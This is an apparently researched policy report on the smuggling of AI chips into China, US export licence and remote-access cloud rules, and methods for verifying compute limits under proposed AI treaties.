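Epoch AI calculated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one using reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other using reports of dealers selling chips in China. Every smuggled chip should in principle pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

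| | Chips leaving legal channels | Chips on sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Starting evidence | Reported cases worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents | Roughly 40 to 150 dealers in 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year |
| Main correction | Authorities and reporters find about 25% of diversion | About 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers |
| Median result | 530,000 | 700,000 |
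| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

Epoch AI ran thousands of simulations, varying each uncertain number, and averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion cases. Averaging made the final range narrower than either original range.

The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its figure of about 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose the known cases amount to 130,000 H100-equivalents after false or exaggerated reports are removed. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000. It is 1.3 million if they find a tenth, and about 160,000 if they find four fifths. Epoch AI considered detection rates across this range plausible.

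The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of cases, and no court has yet established either. Epoch AI allowed for this by counting only part of the chips in some simulations. But if both allegations were mostly wrong, there would be little evidence left for the diversion estimate.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. It used these listings and press reports to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI used the same approach for its dealer calculation. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are probably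 wrong in the same direction.

Differences in counting help explain the gap between these estimates and the documented cases. C4ADS found purchases and shipments that probably contained about 500 chips, but it counted only chips named in documents. Prosecutors count what they hope to prove in court, often years later. In the Hao Global case, Epoch AI counted only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicated had reached China. The units also differ, because one Blackwell chip can count as about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is the best available guide to the total, but its lower end, which is close to the reported cases, is much better supported than its upper end.

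### Licences for five more countries

The smuggling reports help explain the November 2026 licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that BIS considered the risk of diversion through these countries unacceptable. Officials will review each application and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight reports that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless BIS has already approved every company in the transaction.

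American companies do not need a licence to equip their own data centres in the five countries, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report identifying the buyer and its parent company, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. If BIS keeps good records, it will gradually build a list of American-owned chips in Southeast Asia, which it did not have before the licence requirement was introduced.

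The new requirement would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme harder, because a Southeast Asian company buying billions of dollars' worth of servers would have had to explain its plans to BIS before it received any. But licensing officials would have read documents from the same people who allegedly fooled the auditors. Smugglers can also route chips through a country that is not among the five countries, such as India, which C4ADS identified as a transit point.

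Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes US chip controls as having advanced "in fits and starts" since 2022. Smugglers had more than three years to set up in Southeast Asia before chip exports to most of the region needed licences.

### Who checks

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, David Peters, who ran export enforcement at BIS, said that chips were being smuggled. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that the agency had about $191 million in funding. Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 of its officers were checking buyers abroad. These officers also cover other dual-use goods. Peters said that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and officers abroad.

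The agency brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 financial year, more than its funding. Its largest recent settlements were with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for $252 million, and Cadence, which sells chip-design software, for $95 million. Both are established American companies that can afford to pay and have reputations to protect. A trading firm that exists only to smuggle chips may have no assets by the time investigators find it.

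Peters suggested that penalties should start at four times the value of the illegal sale. US law already allows civil penalties of up to twice the value. Suppose a dealer buys chips for $10 million and resells them in China for $17.5 million, in line with the mark-ups Epoch AI reports. If the dealer has a one in four chance of being caught, a penalty of twice the purchase price costs $5 million on average, which is less than the $7.5 million profit. At four times the price, the average cost is $10 million, and smuggling loses money on average. This assumes that the government can collect the penalty, and leaves out the threat of prison, which may deter individuals more than fines do.

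Enforcement inside China is harder still, because American officials cannot enter Chinese data centres at will. When legislators asked whether the Chinese authorities were delaying inspections, Peters said he had not seen evidence of long delays, but agreed that waiting a year would be unreasonable.

### Chips made in China

American licences cannot stop Chinese companies from selling chips they make at home. The main producer is Huawei, which relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally imported about one million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI thinks China's inability to make enough AI chips is probably the most important reason Western hardware dominates.

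In July 2025, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reported a forecast of another 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to install more than 14 million AI processors. The forecast assumed that Chinese production would not grow, so it was probably too low. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its newer 910C chips in 2026, which is still fewer than the number of H200s that the United States approved in six months.

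Some of Huawei's output also depended on foreign supplies, including the TSMC silicon. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory. These controls may matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips, because a chipmaking machine is larger and so harder to smuggle than a chip, and it needs spare parts and engineers from its manufacturer.

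### Whether leaky controls are worth having

Supporters of the controls argue that a delay is valuable even if many chips get through. In Semafor's *Debatable* (2025), the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi says the controls "buy us critical time". Epoch AI's figures support him. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China are a third of its computing power and 3 percent of the world's, China has about 9 percent of the total. If 1.6 million were smuggled instead, its share would still be only about 13 percent. These figures leave out foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, so they understate the computing power those companies could use.

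Chinese companies clearly wanted many more chips than they could get, so low demand doesn't explain China's small share. In about six months, companies sought licences to send them 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and some buyers paid smugglers up to twice the normal price. The licence requests may overstate demand somewhat, because buyers can inflate their orders when they expect to get only part of what they request.

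Opponents argue that controls encourage China to replace American chips sooner. In August 2025 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett defended H20 sales by saying that China would make its own chips if it could not buy American ones. The best evidence from 2026 is the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, China restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. In The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the chips.

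Hassett expected sales to keep China dependent, but when the United States offered to sell, China mostly declined. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before the 2022 controls. The controls probably strengthened its determination, especially when the United States banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months. A buyer cannot rely on a supplier whose policy changes so often, and relaxing the controls later did not restore China's confidence.

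In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed that the United States allow sales of chips slightly better than those China could make in large numbers, and raise the limit as Chinese chips improved. Chinese companies would then have some reason to keep buying American chips, without getting the most powerful ones. The proposal depends on accurate information about Chinese production, which governments and companies have reasons to misstate. It also assumes that the Chinese government would let Chinese companies buy the chips, which it mostly did not do in 2026.

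## Rented computing power and the rules for cloud providers

A Chinese company that cannot get controlled AI chips into China can rent them in another country. For example, it can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the weights. The chips never move, so an inspector who checked them against import records would find none missing. Until November 2026, it was unclear whether US export rules covered this.

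### Why a rule about shipments missed renters

US export controls apply when someone exports an item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Renting out a chip seemed to involve none of these. For nearly twenty years, BIS had held that supplying cloud computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. That position caused little trouble while most cloud customers ran websites and payrolls.

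The October 2023 rule that extended chip controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China. This wording left open whether the rule applied to a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

BIS addressed cloud training more directly in May 2025 but did not ban it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises its policy statement. Under the statement, supplying chips to a cloud firm that would use them to train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" that the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier who finds a red flag must investigate before proceeding, but can proceed if the answers are satisfactory.

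The AI Diffusion Rule would have dealt with renting differently, by requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. A Chinese company could have trained such a model abroad but would have needed a licence to send it home. Holland & Knight notes that BIS dropped this control along with the rest of the rule. A renter can now be stopped only while it is still using the chips.

### Companies that rented

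iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, was an early case. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, which means that suppliers need a licence to send it American goods. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, it got round the chip controls by renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, rented on a much larger scale. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, that it was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These are an analyst's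 estimates, and one cannot tell from a data centre's power supply how many AI chips it contains. But National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of chips, is the largest disputed case. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies avoid export controls, and that its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia seemed to serve customers in China. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that anyone had diverted the chips.

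Import records alone cannot establish whether Megaspeed broke the rules. If it moved chips to China without a licence, that was smuggling. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them, the arrangement was probably lawful under BIS's old guidance. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still in China, it needed a licence to buy the chips, whoever used them.

The US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Listing would make it hard for the company to buy more chips but would not take away the ones it already has.

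### Two earlier attempts

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud firms to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Banks have long had to carry out such "know-your-customer" (KYC) checks. The cloud firms would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which the training reports were based. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, which he left in force.

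The proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian company that owned a data centre could have kept renting computing power to anyone.

Congress considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items under US export controls. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

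### The data-centre rule of November 2026

BIS issued its rule without the new law. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented, and BIS will accept comments until mid-January. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that government departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

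A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. Computing power provided to those companies' foreign subsidiaries also counts. BIS will review each application individually.

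If a data centre starts with only Malaysian customers and later rents enough of its chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer. The owner or operator must then get a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. National Law Review points out that a Chinese company could therefore still rent American chips there without triggering the rule. The January 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify the customer.

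### What 12 million TPP can do

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just below the threshold and 758 exceed it. TPP includes the bit length, so dividing 12 million by 16 gives the speed on 16-bit numbers, 750,000 trillion operations per second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed during training. At 40 percent of peak, 90 days of training would come to:

*7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP*

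Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A customer just below the threshold could therefore do about a ninth of that work in 90 days, and would need more than two years to do all of it.

This makes the threshold look stricter than it is, because developers have learned to train good models with less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. With 750 such chips, that would take a little over five months. The figure excludes earlier experiments, but it suggests that a patient company could train a useful model without a licence. The training run would also pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty after about 39 days.

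Still, BIS set the threshold low by the standards of its earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach it. National Law Review calculates that four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, are already enough to exceed it.

### Renting from several providers

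WilmerHale reads the threshold as applying to the total a data centre supplies to all the companies the rule covers. Ten Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre would therefore exceed it together. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without any of the providers needing a licence. In 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform about as much computation as GPT-4's training used.

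BIS anticipated part of this problem by adding up capacity across "linked data centers". These are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sites count as linked even if the connection is only digital, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one cloud service among several buildings.

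The older rule of October 2023 also covers some smaller arrangements. BIS now says the rule applies when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's total computing power. The following examples assume that the data centre has no other Chinese customers.

| What the Chinese company rents | Total H100s | New rule | 2023 rule, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
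| 800 H100s from a data centre with 5,000 | 800 | Licence needed | Does not apply (16%) |
| 700 from a data centre with 1,000 | 700 | Below the threshold | Licence needed (70%) |
| 700 from each of ten unlinked data centres with 2,000 | 7,000 | Below the threshold | Does not apply (35%) |
| 700 from each of the same ten, run as one system | 7,000 | Licence needed | Does not apply (35%) |
| 5,000 from a data centre in the United States | 5,000 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

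The older rule makes it harder to set up ten small companies that exist only to serve one Chinese customer. To avoid both rules, a data centre that rents out 700 chips to that customer needs at least 700 more for other uses. But many ordinary cloud firms are that large, and neither rule applies to the total a customer rents from unconnected providers. BIS can tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence, but this would help only after it had discovered the arrangement.

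Splitting the work between distant sites makes training one large model inefficient, because the links between them are too slow. A customer that joined the ten sites with its own software would arguably turn them into linked data centres, perhaps without any of the operators realising. But a company that wants to train several smaller models, or run a finished model for its users, can do so at ten separate sites with little loss of efficiency. The rule therefore limits the largest training runs more effectively than it limits how much computing power China can rent.

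Companies may also split their services for legal reasons. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would make those customers' use easier to measure, and it could also produce small, isolated pools that each stay below the threshold.

BIS could close much of this gap by requiring data centres to report their rentals to Chinese companies starting at a much lower threshold, perhaps 50 chips, and then adding up the reports for each customer. The rule currently requires each supplier to learn about the customers of the data centres it supplies, but it does not require anyone to combine this information.

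### Checks passed up the chain

Suppose a server maker receives an order from a Malaysian data centre. The server maker has to obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. The results show that the customers are a bank in Kuala Lumpur, a game studio in Jakarta and an AI start-up in Singapore with a parent company in Hangzhou.

If the start-up will use 900 H100s, the server maker needs a licence before it ships anything. If the start-up will use 600, the data-centre rule does not require a licence, but most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries now need one anyway. If the server maker ships without a licence, it must warn the data centre in writing that BIS has to authorise any later change to a restricted use. If the start-up then doubles its order, the data centre has to apply to BIS for that authorisation.

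If the data centre refused to discuss its customers, BIS would presume that the server maker knew of a prohibited use, according to the Holland & Knight briefing. "Knowledge" in US export law already includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. The presumption also puts pressure on the data centre to answer, because a careful supplier will not sell to it otherwise.

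The checks may not catch a false answer. If the start-up claims to be independent and its papers look convincing, the server maker may have no reason to doubt it. A dishonest data centre will presumably supply a clean list of customers rather than refuse. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, participants showed auditors dummy servers, and a customer list is easier to fake than a room full of machines. The checks will probably work best on honest companies that had never asked who was behind an account.

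Owners can also be hard to classify. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control from China. But whether a licence is required depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may now count a company as an "ultimate parent" if it has control without majority ownership. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a Singapore start-up and appoints two of its five directors, the data centre has to report the link but may not know whether the start-up counts as Chinese.

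### Customers with customers

A Chinese company could also pay a Singapore firm to rent the chips and do the training. The rule covers this because computing power can be "for" a Chinese company that never logs in. Legal 500's lawyers' summary, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), says BIS includes customers who train models for Chinese companies, take part in such training, or provide models to them.

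Without this clause, a front company in Singapore would be enough to evade the rule. But providing models could include much ordinary business. If a Japanese developer trains a model in a Malaysian data centre and sells subscriptions worldwide, a few Chinese firms may be among its thousands of customers. BIS presumably did not intend to count all of the developer's chips as serving China, but the law firms' accounts give no method for deciding how many to count.

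The data centre's operator may also be unable to see what its customers are running. It knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and who pays. But if it rents out whole machines, it may not see the customer's code or data, and many businesses choose a cloud provider partly because it promises not to look. The main technical methods for proving what a data centre is running are still experimental, so in practice the operator will have to ask its customers whom they are working for and decide whether to believe them.

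These questions create a problem of commercial secrecy familiar from arms and chemical inspections. A data centre's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and a server maker that collects such lists may also supply those competitors. Some owners are private individuals, whose details local privacy law may protect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies give sensitive information to their own government or to inspectors who have signed secrecy agreements, whereas under the BIS rule they give it to a supplier. An independent auditor could check the customers and pass on only the result, but BIS would have to accept that.

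### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies can still rent any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content, like the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption allows legitimate business by Chinese retailers and social media companies, some of which are also leading AI developers.

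A system qualifies only if it does nothing else. The definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content, according to WilmerHale, and any system that incorporates a generative model, according to Legal 500. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report the Chinese company's name, the computing power it uses and the checks carried out. Over time, these reports could give BIS a partial record of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

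The same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, so a company that reports 10,000 H100s for recommendations could use a tenth of them for something else and exceed the threshold. The data centre's operator might notice a change in how the chips communicate, but it would need some technical skill and a reason to look. Companies have also begun to build recommender systems from the kinds of models that generate text, which may make the legal distinction harder to apply even to honest customers.

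### Ninety days for existing customers

A data centre that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS may learn from the licence applications about arrangements that no earlier rule required anyone to report.

The legal basis for this deadline is unclear. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the data centre would break by continuing, or define "significant", though the term seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. The threat of losing future supplies should work on a growing cloud firm that wants Nvidia's next chips, but it is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs and expects to close in three years.

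### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS also claimed that some of this business had been illegal since 2023. It wrote that the older rule "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments whose recipient or end user was a Chinese company. In its view, chips were also "for" a Chinese company that bought them through someone else, or that was the main remote user of the data centre. BIS told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves.

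The wording gives BIS a reasonable argument. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a data centre built to serve one Chinese company seems to be for that company. The claim is also compatible with the old guidance on cloud services, because shipping chips to provide a service might need a licence even if providing the service is not an export.

But BIS had not acted as if this were the law. In May 2025 it described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use, which would be odd if that training already needed a licence. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. These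 firms advise companies that may have to defend themselves, so they have reason to stress the doubts. Still, a cloud firm that read the public guidance in 2024 could easily have concluded that it was allowed to rent to ByteDance.

BIS's examples involve a Chinese buyer or a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Even on BIS's reading, a large provider with a few Chinese customers would probably not have violated the 2023 rule. BIS's claim is therefore narrower than some reactions suggest, such as National Law Review's description of BIS as holding that cloud services to China had always been a violation.

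Whether BIS has the power to regulate renting is a separate dispute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and its regulations define a transfer to include a change in how somebody uses an item within a foreign country. BIS can argue that it is regulating the use of American chips, not the cloud service. Critics can reply that this would make taking on almost any new cloud customer a transfer, which BIS had denied for nearly two decades. The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review, so companies may have difficulty getting a judge to settle the question. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passed it, would remove most of the doubt about future cases but not about what was legal in 2023.

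### What host countries can add

American officials cannot enter a Malaysian data centre without permission, so enforcing the rule depends heavily on the countries where the chips are. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip licences. These threats are credible because Malaysia wants American chips and exports a great deal to the United States. They may also make a government reluctant to publish evidence that data centres in its country are breaking the rule.

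Malaysia started supervising the trade before BIS acted. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export or re-export American AI chips. In November 2026, shortly before the BIS rule, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Officials can compare the number of chips a data centre has imported with the power it uses. Each H100 needs roughly one kilowatt, including cooling, so a data centre that has imported 5,000 should draw about five megawatts when busy. If it draws only one megawatt for months, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. A draw of ten megawatts may mean that it has undeclared chips, though it may also have many ordinary servers. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so officials would need to know the models as well as the number.

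But Malaysia would learn only where the chips are and how heavily they are used, not who is using them. A data centre can draw the same power whether its customers are Chinese or Malaysian. To help enforce the BIS rule, Malaysia would also have to collect customer records and share them with the United States. That would do some harm to an industry that grew partly by serving China.

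## Counting privately owned chips under a compute limit

US export rules are meant to limit the chips that go to other countries, but an agreed limit on computing power would have to count the chips on both sides, including those that companies use at home. The most detailed plan for doing this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. They fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction, and want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely.

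### Private owners in the MIRI draft

The draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would apply to companies as well as governments. The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that much compute. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need advance approval and have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing, so either government could block a company's work in the other country.

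Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but any cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small firms and university departments but few individuals. A data centre with more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where it was. Owners of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a larger site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do.

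Because the limit applies to everybody, a government could not escape it by giving the work to a company, as the US Army did with its helicopter maintenance. But the draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, and rely more on automatic monitoring there. This could make checks weakest where a government has the most control, so a government that wanted to hide a training run might prefer its own secret data centre to a commercial one. Scher and colleagues accept that unequal treatment could also seem unfair and weaken the agreement.

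### From the factory to the training run

In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and divided the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules. For declared chips, the proposals can be summarized in six steps.

| Step | Private party that must cooperate | What it provides | State of the method in late 2026 |
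|---|---|---|---|
| Factory monitoring | TSMC, memory makers and packagers | Output of processors, memory and finished chips | Few sites to watch, but no international inspectorate |
| Chain of custody | Server makers, distributors and freight firms | Serial numbers and a record of each handover | Firms keep business records, but nobody combines them |
| Register of owners | Anyone with a cluster above the limit | Location, model, quantity and serial numbers | Needs new laws but no new technology |
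| Inspection | Data-centre operators | Access to count chips and install cameras | Could begin at once if governments agreed |
| Location checks | Chip designers and data-centre operators | Signals that show roughly where a chip is | Commercial software exists, but not a version that resists a hostile government |
| Proof of use | Cloud firms and AI developers | Records of computing jobs, with code and data for checking | Mostly research |

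Suppose a French cloud company orders 2,000 H100s. Each needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the packager should use 10,000 stacks. If the packager received 11,000 and cannot show inspectors the other 1,000, it may have made 200 undeclared chips. The League of Nations' inspectors could have compared gun steel with guns in the same way, but steel had many other uses, whereas most high-bandwidth memory goes into AI chips.

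The server maker, distributor and freight firm then record the serial numbers each time the chips change hands. Under the MIRI draft, governments would announce the transfer at least 14 days in advance and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve it. France would add the chips to its register, which it would have to update every 90 days. Inspectors would count the chips and compare serial numbers. If 50 were missing, the custody records would show who last had them.

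Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new chips from factory to data centre, because so few factories can make them. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. They considered only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that physical inspections could begin immediately, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. They added that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Data-centre owners would probably resist this to protect their customers' secrets.

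### The chip balance

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there:

*opening stock + production and imports − exports and scrap − closing stock = material unaccounted for*

The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a country starts the year with 8 million H100-equivalents, makes or imports 3 million, and exports or scraps 1 million. It should end the year with 10 million. If inspectors find 9.8 million, 200,000 are unaccounted for. But if the count is accurate only to within 2 percent, inspectors could not tell whether those chips had been hidden or the count was slightly off.

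Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its annual accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes may be enough for a bomb.

How much error a chip count can tolerate depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in MIRI's draft and in two other plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The latter two limit a cluster's speed, which the table converts to H100s at one petaFLOP per second per chip.

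| Proposal | Limit on one cluster | Largest error that would not hide such a cluster among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 0.00016% |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence above about 100 | 0.001% |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licence above about 1,000 | 0.01% |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above about 100,000 | 1% |

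A 2 percent error is too large for any of these limits. Running together at the speed MIRI assumes, the 200,000 missing H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half. The other two plans allow training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in about two months.

Chips should be easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Independent mistakes also partly cancel out. If inspectors count 10,000 chips at each of 1,000 sites and are typically wrong by 200 in either direction, the error in the total is about 200 × √1,000, or 6,300 chips, which is 0.06 percent. But errors in the same direction add up, so if every site reports 200 working chips as broken and sells them, the total is off by 200,000. Under the MIRI draft, broken chips therefore count as working until officials have watched someone destroy them.

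Public information is far from this accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to named owners. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more research would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent, unexplained. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15 percent of the chips. Governments could do better by compelling companies to open their sales records.

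### Searching for undeclared sites

The balance can show that chips are missing but not where they are, so inspectors would also have to search for them. Searching gets much harder as the sites get smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower seen by satellite on such a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, an automatic system for reading satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

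Inspectors can also use electricity records, but they need help from power companies. These records produce many false leads, since factories and cryptocurrency miners also use large amounts of power around the clock. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors can use satellites without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to the country's airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government is actively hiding a site, inspectors cannot rule out even one as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

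Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. The two methods support each other. Inspectors need not worry about a hidden site of 100,000 chips if the balance leaves only 5,000 unexplained, but they must keep looking if it leaves 200,000.

People may be more likely than cooling equipment to reveal a secret site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These three need little new technology and could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. A secret project with twenty loyal employees may never produce an informant, but a government runs a greater risk of exposure if its project needs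 hundreds of builders and technicians.

In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would pay for such information, though the bill still needed the approval of the House of Representatives. According to the press report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their evidence. The law also supports an employee who reports a smuggler, whereas one who reports their own government's secret data centre to a rival may be charged with treason. A treaty would have to protect that person, probably by helping them leave the country.

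### Signals from the chips

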